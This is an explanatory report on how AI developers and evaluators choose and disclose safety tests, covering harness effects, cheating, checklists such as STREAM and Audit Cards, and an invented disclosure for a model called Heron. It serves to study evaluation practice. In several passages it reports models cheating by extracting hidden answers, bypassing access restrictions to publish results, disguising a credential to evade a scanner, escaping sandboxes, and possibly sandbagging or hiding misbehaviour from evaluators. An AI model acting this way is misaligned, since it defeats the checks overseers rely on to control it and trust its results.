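OpenAI's products keep the model's reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. When OpenAI turned on both settings for the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its customers use these settings, so the lower score understated how well the model would play for them.

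ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so the harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did.

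Both scores are accurate. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. The Provider Adapter better shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is usually what matters for a dangerous capability because an attacker will use whichever software works better.

Readers can be misled even when the evaluator discloses the set-up. ARC Prize clearly labelled its two results, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The like-for-like improvement is still huge, but it is about eightfold rather than thirteenfold.

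To detect this kind of gap, a reader needs to know which version the evaluators tested, what changed afterwards, and how the tools, memory and safeguards in the test compared with those in the product. The reader also needs to know how long the test runs lasted, because an agent that behaves well for 20 minutes of testing may behave differently when a customer leaves it working for two days.

### What counts as a success

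Evaluators can also get very different results from the same set of runs, depending on how they score cheating. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at its usual 50% success rate, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR usually counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

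METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The highest, which counts cheating attempts as successes, probably overstates the model's ability, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. The lowest, which counts them as failures, may understate it, because the model might have solved some of the tasks if it had not found a shortcut. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks may affect how often a model cheats, so a different evaluator could have seen a different rate.

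The cheating is also a result in its own right, because someone worried about cybersecurity would want to know that a model found and exploited weaknesses in its test environment, regardless of how this affected its time horizon.

METR fell back on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The evaluation was done under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would have had no reason to suspect these difficulties.

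### When tests overstate ability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often perform impressively in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. One cause is contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions. Most developers do not track or disclose this. Another is that tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult. In one study that the report cites, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but its documentation, formatting and quality still needed a lot of work before a real project could use it. In another, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks when they used AI, though they believed it had made them faster.

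Training can widen this gap. *Open-World Evaluations* argues that companies increasingly train their models on tasks that resemble benchmarks. A model can then improve on test questions without becoming more useful elsewhere. For example, a model that guesses when unsure will score better on a multiple-choice medical exam than one that admits uncertainty, but guessing is bad practice in a clinic.

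*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) treats a score as the joint product of at least five things: the system, the harness, the effort spent on elicitation, the population that the evaluators sampled, and any overlap with the training data. It observes that researchers who study contamination and those who study elicitation rarely cite each other. As a result, a developer can keep its questions secret and still publish a score that nobody can interpret, because it didn't report the harness and the elicitation budget.

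The same test can overstate a model's ability in some ways and understate it in others. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated company networks that lacked some of the usual security features, so the results could overstate how well the model would do against a well-defended company. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so the results could also understate what it would do with more. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access to the network. Nobody knows the size of either error, so the results can't be corrected for them.

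Whether a test score overstates or understates a model's capabilities also depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that plans to let a model handle its accounts needs it to succeed nearly every time, on messy records that no benchmark contains, so test scores are likely to be too optimistic for that purpose. An attacker may need one success in 100 attempts and can choose the easiest target. A safety decision based on the average score may then be too lax, even if the same score greatly overstates how useful the model would be to a buyer. The International AI Safety Report mainly criticises tests for overstating what AI systems can do, but it also says that results depend so heavily on the examples and prompts that it is hard to prove a system can't do a dangerous task.

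### Gaps that no known test would have closed

Evaluators could have closed many of these gaps by making different choices, such as hiring a chemist, raising the token limit or running 100 attempts instead of 10. Other gaps arise because models behave in ways that nobody expected.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests of its long-running model had missed. These failures led the company to pause internal access to the model. In one case, the model was told to share its results only inside the company, but it spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then published the results. In another, it disguised a credential so that an automated scanner wouldn't block it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and the problem was visible only in the whole sequence.

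OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That is surely true, but better priorities might still have caught these failures. OpenAI also says that tests should match the length of real use, and that tests designed for models that work for shorter periods may miss such problems. Running a test for longer than an hour was possible before July 2026, and the unauthorised publication itself happened during an internal evaluation, on a public benchmark about training small language models. But earlier models had given up when they met the same kind of restriction, so OpenAI had less reason to build a long test of what a model does after an action is blocked. OpenAI doesn't say how long its earlier tests ran, or whether it considered longer ones and decided against them, so readers can't judge how much of the gap came from a choice.

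The Hugging Face break-in that summer is weaker evidence about testing, because OpenAI's underestimate of that model could have come from either a test that missed something or an untested guess.

OpenAI built new evaluations from the internal failures. It reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations also made the model behave more safely in use. It then replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because chance affects what the model does in each replay. Other developers could fairly claim in the spring of 2026 that they hadn't thought of such a test, but any that skip it now are choosing to prioritise other things.

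A harder problem arises when a model behaves well because it has learned what evaluators look for. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly open, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that evaluators cannot distinguish real improvement from concealment through ordinary testing before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. More attempts or a bigger token budget would not make up for the lack of that access.

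A developer that keeps quiet about its priorities hides the gaps it already knows about, so customers, regulators and other evaluators can't allow for them or run the missing tests themselves. The silence doesn't create these gaps, since the hypothetical Heron's knowledge of chemical weapons would be the same whether or not its developer admitted that nobody had tested it. A developer can't disclose a gap it hasn't noticed, but it can say how long its longest test ran. An outsider who knows that customers leave the model working for days could then ask what happens after the test ends.

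## What do developers' reports now say about their testing priorities?

Researchers have reviewed published evaluations either by reading a few model reports closely against a checklist or by collecting thousands of scores and looking for missing information. Both methods show more about how well developers describe the tests they ran than about which tests they decided not to run.

### Three reports against a checklist

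Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the proposed reporting standard. They looked only at benchmarks for chemical and biological risk, not at uplift studies or red-teaming. For each benchmark, they judged whether the report met each STREAM item fully, partly or not at all. In most cases two of them judged independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object before the results were final.

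STREAM has 28 items, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so the overall count uses 23. At least one report fully met eight of these items, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven. The count uses the best description of any benchmark in any report, so it overstates how much each individual report discloses.

| Report and benchmark | Items met at least partly | Share |
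|---|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4, best-described benchmark | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-described benchmarks | 5 of 19 | 26% |

None of the three reports gave a sample question or full details of elicitation. Without those details, a reader can't tell how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's capabilities. The reports also left out which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual benchmarks, and OpenAI has said that it sets indicative thresholds in advance, but neither explained which combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating.

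In one case, the question format hid a real improvement from one model to the next. OpenAI tested o3 on an early version of SecureBio's virology benchmark in a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, where they had to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the format in its report, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one, but OpenAI did not warn readers that the format might affect the comparison.

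Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest step forward. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had also taken the harder version of the virology test. But only Google DeepMind's report gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology results.

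The reviewers helped to write STREAM, so they were grading reports against their own checklist, which didn't exist when the companies wrote those reports. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, because some other companies had published little or nothing. Practice across the industry in 2025 was therefore probably worse than these figures suggest. The reviewers' overall impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

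STREAM's bigger limit for studying testing priorities is that none of its items covers the tests a developer left out. A developer could get full marks for describing its biology benchmarks without mentioning that it had cancelled an uplift study.

### A hundred thousand scores

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) took the second approach. They built an online tool that brings together about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. The tool flags missing information, such as the prompt template, the token limit or the temperature (a setting for how random the model's answers are).

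They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported comparable results, the outsiders had given 16.6% of these settings and the developers had given none.

For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Many of the single scores would therefore probably change if another organisation ran the test, although the benchmarks that several organisations choose to run may not be typical.

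The authors also report that the documentation for the median benchmark covered only 10.7% of the fields in their scheme. This figure is weaker evidence about developers' reports, because it depends on how each benchmark's creators documented it. A language model also compiles some of the records from papers and online repositories, so a field could be empty because the model missed the information.

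The collected results cover fewer than 3% of the about 3.7 million possible pairs of the 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Most of the gaps are harmless, such as a small translation model having no score for repairing software. Where a gap does matter, the missing score doesn't prove that nobody ran the test, because the developer may have kept the score private or published it somewhere that the tool doesn't cover.

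Reuel and colleagues' tool leaves out most decisions that evaluators make before and during a test, such as running a pilot or committing to a protocol, because published documents rarely record them. Records of those decisions would show which tests a developer planned and then abandoned. Without them, the tool can show that a score is hard to interpret, but not why the developer ran that test instead of another.

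It can show what a score covers, though. In the paper's example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH refers only to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. A safety claim about "cybersecurity" or "biology" could also prove narrower than it sounds if readers could trace it to the tasks behind it.

### What OpenAI explains

Some recent reports state testing priorities directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. In one test, a deployment simulation, OpenAI has the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then automatically labels the results. From this OpenAI estimated, for example, that Sol would break its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies.

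OpenAI ran the simulation only on Sol, explaining that it was still expanding its use of the technique. It also left out users who hadn't allowed it to use their data, and multimodal conversations, which include material such as images. These omissions could matter. For example, on a separate set of difficult prompts, Sol avoided disallowed gore 70.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Terra and 58.5% for Luna. OpenAI chose those prompts because earlier models had handled them badly, so the scores don't predict everyday failure rates, but the differences are a good reason not to assume that Sol's forecast holds for Terra and Luna.

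In the same section, OpenAI says it couldn't fairly check the forecasts from its previous report because it had since changed the simulation too much. It promises to prioritise such checks in future.

When OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in August 2026, it said it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because that setting reflects the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest. Each choice suits its purpose, but the safety results give little information about the higher settings that a minority use. OpenAI also claims that the highest setting gives an upper bound on capability. This is too strong, because better tools or prompts could raise the score. OpenAI's earlier o3 report described evaluations as a lower bound.

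OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess a capability threshold from "additional informational assessments". This is useful because readers can see which results were meant to inform a decision. The contents page lists tests for the High and Critical thresholds in biology, only the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and only the High threshold in AI self-improvement.

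According to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement, the first of its externally released models to do so. The contents page has no separate heading for tests of how far Astra is from the Critical threshold, although the informational assessments may bear on this.

Results from the most important tests can still be hard to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly from the previous model, and he worries about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI also reported that Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A lower score could therefore reflect chance, a real loss of ability or sandbagging.

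### Conclusions that Anthropic carries over

Anthropic often judges a new model by comparing it with a more capable one it has already assessed. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reached a similar conclusion. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and cited Fable 5's very low alignment risk.

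This is a reasonable way to save effort on testing for dangerous capabilities, since a weaker model is unlikely to do what a stronger one couldn't. But a model that is weaker overall may still be better at the one skill an attacker lacks, so a reader would want to see the models compared on each dangerous capability.

The argument works less well for how a model tends to behave. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models, even though other Claude models were more capable. A developer therefore can't skip alignment tests just because it has a stronger model. Anthropic appears to have run such tests on Opus 5, since it also reported that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties.

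A conclusion carried over from another model can also go out of date. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low in its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Someone who read only the July report on Opus 5 would know only the older, lower rating.

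Older models can matter more than their ranking suggests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. When Fable blocks a request, Anthropic has an older model answer it, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 the biology ones. The riskiest requests therefore go to two models that Anthropic had assessed partly by comparison with stronger ones, which makes direct tests of Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and Opus 5 on biology more valuable.

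Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes a trial in which teams used the model for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These are guesses about what people could have done unaided, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

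Anthropic also disclosed that the teams had significant operational difficulties, which could have lowered the results. Some of these difficulties came from the product and its tools, and not necessarily from the model. A better-organised team might have got better results with the same model.

Help Net Security reports that, in another test, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, and says it also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal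 use and outside testing.

### Five questions about individual tests

The table below shows what developers disclose about their tests: what they left out, what they dropped or carried over from earlier work, how much effort they spent, what limits of time or cost they faced, and why they made these choices. "Absent" means the report's section on that test doesn't give the information, though another section might. A dash means no judgement is made.

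| Report and test | Left out | Dropped or carried over | Effort | Limits of time or cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, difficult prompts (section 3.1.1) | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| GPT-5.6, deployment simulation (section 3.1.2) | Stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| GPT-5.6, image tests (section 3.2) | Absent | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
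| GPT-5.6, destructive actions (section 3.3) | Absent | Stated | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| GPT-5.6 August update, level of reasoning | – | – | Stated | – | Stated |
| Claude Opus 5, alignment risk (executive summary) | – | Stated | – | – | Partly stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, biology trial (section 2.2) | – | – | Stated | Partly stated | – |

In the four GPT-5.6 sections, OpenAI is best at explaining what it changed or reused. It says it replaced an older set of prompts because models had come close to the maximum score. It also says it used to add cautious instructions to stop models from overwriting users' files, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without them. Readers can take this into account when comparing Sol's score of 0.83 on avoiding overwrites with GPT-5.5's 0.88.

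A near-perfect score is a better reason to add a harder test than to drop the old one, because an easy test can still show that a new model has got worse. For example, on the replacement prompts about extremism, three OpenAI models in a row scored 1.000, and then GPT-5.5 scored 0.925.

The sections are weakest at reporting how much testing was done. The section on difficult prompts gives scores to three decimal places but omits the number of prompts, which readers need to judge whether a difference in scores could be chance. Readers can sometimes work out a likely number. If each prompt is scored as a pass or a fail, the smallest set that could produce all the extremism scores has 53 prompts, and the smallest for gore has 65. The actual sets may be multiples of these. With 53 prompts, GPT-5.5's drop from a perfect score would amount to four failures, which could easily be chance. The gap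 on gore between GPT-5.5, at 0.800, and Luna, at 0.585, is much harder to attribute to chance.

OpenAI gives one large figure for effort, more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) spent on an automated search for prompts that would defeat its safeguards across many requests. This is equivalent to running 1,000 such chips for about a month. The figure shows that OpenAI took this search seriously, but it doesn't measure how hard the company worked to draw out the models' dangerous capabilities.

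Developers mention time and money least often in these sections. OpenAI says it is still expanding the deployment simulation, but doesn't say whether computing power, staff or the launch date limited it. The reason could affect the next report, since a developer that ran out of time could test Terra and Luna after launch, while one that lacked computing power might leave them out again.

Developers may also have unstated reasons for withholding information. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers might withhold elicitation details for security or commercial reasons, and sample questions because they could reveal sensitive information or end up in training data. They recommend redacting the sensitive parts of questions and having a third party attest to the full elicitation details. These concerns wouldn't prevent a developer from reporting how many prompts it used.

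### Why length is a poor measure

Model reports can be very long. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 ran to 232 pages. A longer report can include more detail, but its length doesn't show how the developer divided its effort.

In the GPT-5.6 report, the sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement are each about 11 pages long. Their similar length doesn't show that OpenAI spent the same amount on each. The update on sandbagging, which covers an evaluation by Apollo Research, is about one page long, but one page can summarise weeks of work.

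The contents page also has headings for only two of OpenAI's five Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. The other three are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, and nuclear and radiological capability. OpenAI may have covered the first two of these in the section on self-improvement. Readers would learn more about OpenAI's priorities from one sentence on whether it tested each of the three than from several extra pages on cybersecurity.

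A longer section sometimes just means that the developer had a problem to explain. The GPT-5.6 report has about seven pages of tests on the model's written reasoning, including its monitorability, or how well someone could detect misbehaviour by reading it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 28 pages on monitorability. OpenAI found that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably accounts for some of the extra length.

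A short report can also depend on a longer one. In October 2026, OpenAI published its results for GPT-6.1 Terra in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum's page count alone would understate what OpenAI had disclosed about the model.

Small details can change how a reader should interpret a result. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 report, Anthropic corrected the token budget in section 8.11.3 from 1 million tokens to unlimited. Larger budgets can substantially raise scores, so a reader of the original had good reason to think that the model could do much better with more tokens.

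## What have researchers proposed that evaluators disclose?

Four proposals for better reporting cover different things: what each score means, what resources the evaluators had, which assumptions connect the tests to a claim of safety, and what every evaluation report should contain at minimum. All four concern how to report tests in general, so each would reveal only some of a developer's priorities.

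### What score would be worrying

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out the standard that Reed and colleagues used to compare three model reports. Its items fall into six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how evaluators built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of results. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. On each item, a report earns half a point for meeting a specified minimum and a full point for also giving further specified details.

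Under STREAM, a developer has to explain whether a test can "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and for full credit it must give the scores that would do so. In STREAM's invented example, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting rules out expert-level ability, because science and engineering undergraduates score 60% and the questions are easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, so the developer would have to test further. The developer must also say whether it chose the 60% threshold before or after it ran the test. This kind of disclosure would have answered Mowshowitz's complaint that he couldn't tell what biology score would have worried Anthropic.

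Other items apply to the whole report. The developer states what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long its staff had to consider the results before launch, and whether anyone seriously disagreed. In another invented example, three of the eight people on a safety team dissent, and one of them wants four to six more weeks of red-teaming before any decision on release. From a real entry of that kind, outsiders would learn that staff disagreed about whether a test was thorough enough, which they could not learn from the scores.

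STREAM's item on time covers only the time spent interpreting results, so a developer could rush through its tests in a weekend, spend a month interpreting the scores and still get full credit. STREAM covers shortened tests but not tests that a developer never ran. A developer that runs 50 questions from a 500-question benchmark has to report both numbers and say how it chose the 50.

McCaslin and colleagues deliberately judge only the reporting. A developer can get full marks for badly designed tests if it tells readers enough to see the flaws. This makes grading more consistent, because graders don't have to settle scientific disputes. Five people scored two reports with a near-final version of the grading scheme, and the authors then clarified its wording. But a high mark is no evidence that the model is safe or that the developer tested the right things.

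### What time and money the evaluators had

STREAM mentions money mainly as a possible reason for not comparing the model with human experts. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask about resources much more directly in *Audit Cards*. Their template covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They want evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. Evaluators can do this in a separate document or in a section of the model report.

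The checklist includes several questions about priorities. Evaluators should say which aspects of the system they excluded, how much computing power and staff time they had, and whether they had time for comprehensive testing. They should also say whether they had the resources to do everything they planned, and which constraints limited the scope or depth of their work. Honest answers to the last two questions would have revealed most of what the developer of Heron, the invented model with no chemistry tests, left out of its report.

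Staufer and colleagues then checked how much of this information evaluators already published. They scored 20 reports on advanced models, dated from October 2023 to February 2025. A report received two points for each element it covered comprehensively, one for each it covered minimally and none for each it omitted.

| Element | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| Scope and goals | 1.25 |
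| Methods | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (how the developer chose and paid the evaluators) | 0.15 |

Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access or resources, and none earned more than one point for it. No report specified what would make its results out of date, such as further training. The researchers also reviewed 21 governance documents, including laws, international declarations and company policies. Only two called for evaluators to report their access and resources.

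The scoring scale is coarse, and the reports are old by the standards of the field, but the differences within one company are still informative. Of two Google documents from December 2024, the model card for Gemma 2 averaged 0.56 across all the elements and the paper on Gemini 1.5 averaged 1.44. The difference probably arises because a short card and a long paper follow different conventions, which a template could change. A company-wide policy of secrecy can't explain it.

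Staufer and colleagues also interviewed people who build, write and use evaluations. One, who develops evaluations at an AI company, said that resources, including time, are often hard to measure in a chaotic situation. This is a fair reason for omitting staff hours, which people split between projects, but a weaker one for omitting the dates when evaluators received the model and had to finish.

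### Which assumptions have to hold

A developer could report all of its tests and resources and still draw the wrong conclusion from a low score. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want regulators to make developers list the assumptions behind such conclusions and defend them to outside experts.

For a model that already exists, they identify three assumptions:

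- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail at the dangerous task it stands for.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

Heron's developer would struggle to defend the first assumption. It would have to argue that chemical weapons weren't a relevant threat, or that some other test covered them, and a chemist could check either claim. The second assumption would be hard to defend in the earlier example of the insider who attacks a power station, where evaluators tested whether a model could move from machine to machine on a network. If the model could instead help the insider trick a colleague into handing over a password, a failure on the network test would be little evidence about the danger.

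Barnett and Thiergart add seven assumptions about future models. Developers often test for precursors, abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. These tests give warning only if the precursors do come first and developers test often enough to catch them before the dangerous ability arrives. A developer would therefore have to defend how often it tests as well as what it tests.

The authors think developers may be able to justify the first three assumptions for misuse, if their evaluators understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They are much more pessimistic about AI systems that cause harm on their own, because such a system might find a route that no human has considered. They would still have evaluators run the tests, but a developer that couldn't justify its assumptions would not be allowed to cite the results as proof of safety, and would have to stop development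 if the system were high-risk.

People who think that current models pose little risk will find a halt disproportionate, since by the paper's own account nobody can yet meet the standard for autonomous systems. But a regulator could require the disclosure without the halt. That might even produce franker answers, because a developer that expects to be shut down for admitting a weak assumption has an incentive to defend it as strong, and the outside experts would have to catch the exaggeration.

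Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would show readers where an argument for safety is weakest, but not necessarily why the developer left it weak. For example, Heron's developer could defend its lack of chemistry tests at length without mentioning that its chemist had left.

### How much every evaluator should disclose

The least demanding of the four proposals is ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian ministry that hosts the country's AI Safety Institute. It belongs to a series of posts by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At a minimum, ISED wants evaluators to state:

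- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it applies to
- what they measured and how
- which model or system they tested, and with what settings
- the limitations of the results, including the statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest.

The item on settings can be demanding when evaluators test a complete product with guardrails and tools. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), another post in the series, covers this kind of testing.

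ISED says that disclosure beyond the minimum should be proportionate to the system's potential impact and risk, with transparency as the default. This is sensible for a translation tool, which shouldn't need a hundred-page report. But much of what people know about a system's risks comes from evaluations. Heron's developer ran no chemistry tests, so it has no worrying chemistry result and could sincerely conclude that a short report is proportionate. A safer rule would base the level of disclosure on facts known before testing, such as the computing power used in training or the previous model's results.

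ISED also asks evaluators to explain why they chose their methods, but not why they rejected other tests.

Another post in the series, by France's AI evaluation institute, is about prioritisation. According to AISI's summary, it advises evaluators to start from the decision their work will inform, begin with light tests and state the limitations clearly in their report. The network's best-practice document for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), has a section on how to select evaluations. Evaluators who follow this advice will already have reasons for their selection, so publishing those reasons would take little extra time.

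### What none of the four requires

| Proposal | Omitted capabilities | Severity judgements | Cost | Time | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues, STREAM | Only cuts within a test | Overall risk level, for tested risks | As a reason for having no human baseline | Time to interpret results | Why each test suits its threat |
| Staufer and colleagues, Audit Cards | Aspects of the system outside the scope | None | Computing power, staff and funding | Time allowed, and whether it was enough | Choice of methods, effect of constraints |
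| Barnett and Thiergart, Declare and Justify | Indirectly, through the defence of the threat list | None | None | None | Defence of each assumption |
| ISED, minimum | Only as a general limitation | None | None | None | Purpose and choice of methods |

No proposal requires a developer to list the capabilities it considered but didn't test, or the tests it planned and then cancelled. Staufer and colleagues come close to requiring the second when they ask whether resources were sufficient for everything planned, but an evaluator could answer "no" without saying what it had dropped. None of the proposals includes a question about how the developer ranked one risk against another.

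These gaps probably arise because three of the four proposals each cover a single evaluation or audit, while setting priorities means comparing evaluations. A developer could fully describe both its biology test and its cyber test without explaining why it spent eight weeks on one and two days on the other. Barnett and Thiergart consider the whole set of threats, but they focus on whether the set is complete rather than how the developer divided its effort.

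A requirement to list omissions needs a limit, because no developer can list everything it didn't test. A workable list would include the capabilities named in the developer's own safety framework, the tests it ran on its previous model, and the tests it had planned for the new one, all of which come from existing documents. If the people who build evaluations also documented the burden of running them, as Mougan and colleagues ask, readers could judge whether that burden justified an omission.

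### A specimen disclosure

The following is an illustration. Heron, its developer and all the details are invented.

| Question | Answer from Heron's developer |
|---|---|
| How did the company rank the risks? | By possible deaths in a single incident: biological attack first, chemical attack second, cyberattack third. One of its three advisers would put cyberattack first. |
| What did it test? | Biology, with 300 questions. Cyber, with 40 capture-the-flag challenges, one attempt at each, a standard prompt and no extra training. Outside experts spent two days red-teaming. |
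| What did it consider but not test? | Chemistry. The company's only chemist left in March, and it has not hired another. No earlier result suggests that Heron is weak in chemistry. |
| What did it cancel or cut? | An eight-week uplift study in biology, which it planned in January and cancelled in April to save about $700,000. It cut the cyber challenges from ten attempts each to one. |
| What time and staff did it have? | Five people for three weeks. The cyber tests began nine days before release, and staff had two days to interpret the results. |
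| What result would have delayed the release? | The company set no threshold before testing. |
| What is it withholding? | The biology questions and the red-teamers' prompts. A government institute has read both and confirms that these descriptions are accurate. |
| What will it do next? | Make ten attempts at each cyber challenge within 30 days of release. Test chemistry before releasing the next model. |

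The ranking and the list of omissions are most useful together. They show that the company considers a chemical attack the second most serious risk but did not test for it, so staffing influenced its tests more than severity did. Readers could not have learned this from Heron's scores. An outside laboratory with a chemist would also know where its help was most needed.

The specimen couldn't replace STREAM because it would fail many of STREAM's items. It omits who wrote the biology questions, how the company graded the answers and how uncertain the scores are. It would fill about a page at the front of a report that included those details.

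### Declaring tests in advance

Heron's developer could still have written its answers after seeing the results and chosen the most flattering reasons. One remedy is to register a plan beforehand with a credible third party. On one item, McCaslin and colleagues give full credit only if the developer says whether it registered in advance how it would interpret its results.

Registration is meant to prevent selective reporting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. In a safety evaluation, a developer may be tempted to publish only the trial that found nothing. Suppose a model really does help novices make a pathogen, and a single study has an 80% chance of detecting this. If the developer runs three independent studies, there is a 49% chance that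 at least one misses the effect. The developer could then publish only that study without saying anything false. Outsiders could learn from a register that the other two studies should have results, but not what those results were.

A developer that registers only how it will interpret its test results can still make a higher risk rating less likely by cancelling a test. In STREAM's invented example, the developer raises its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is a large effect in an uplift study. If the developer cancels the study but keeps the rule, three of the remaining four conditions must hold. If each condition has an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance of a higher rating falls from 50% to 31%, even though the developer has followed its registered rule. The developer should therefore also register the list of tests and say in advance what happens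 to the rule if it drops one.

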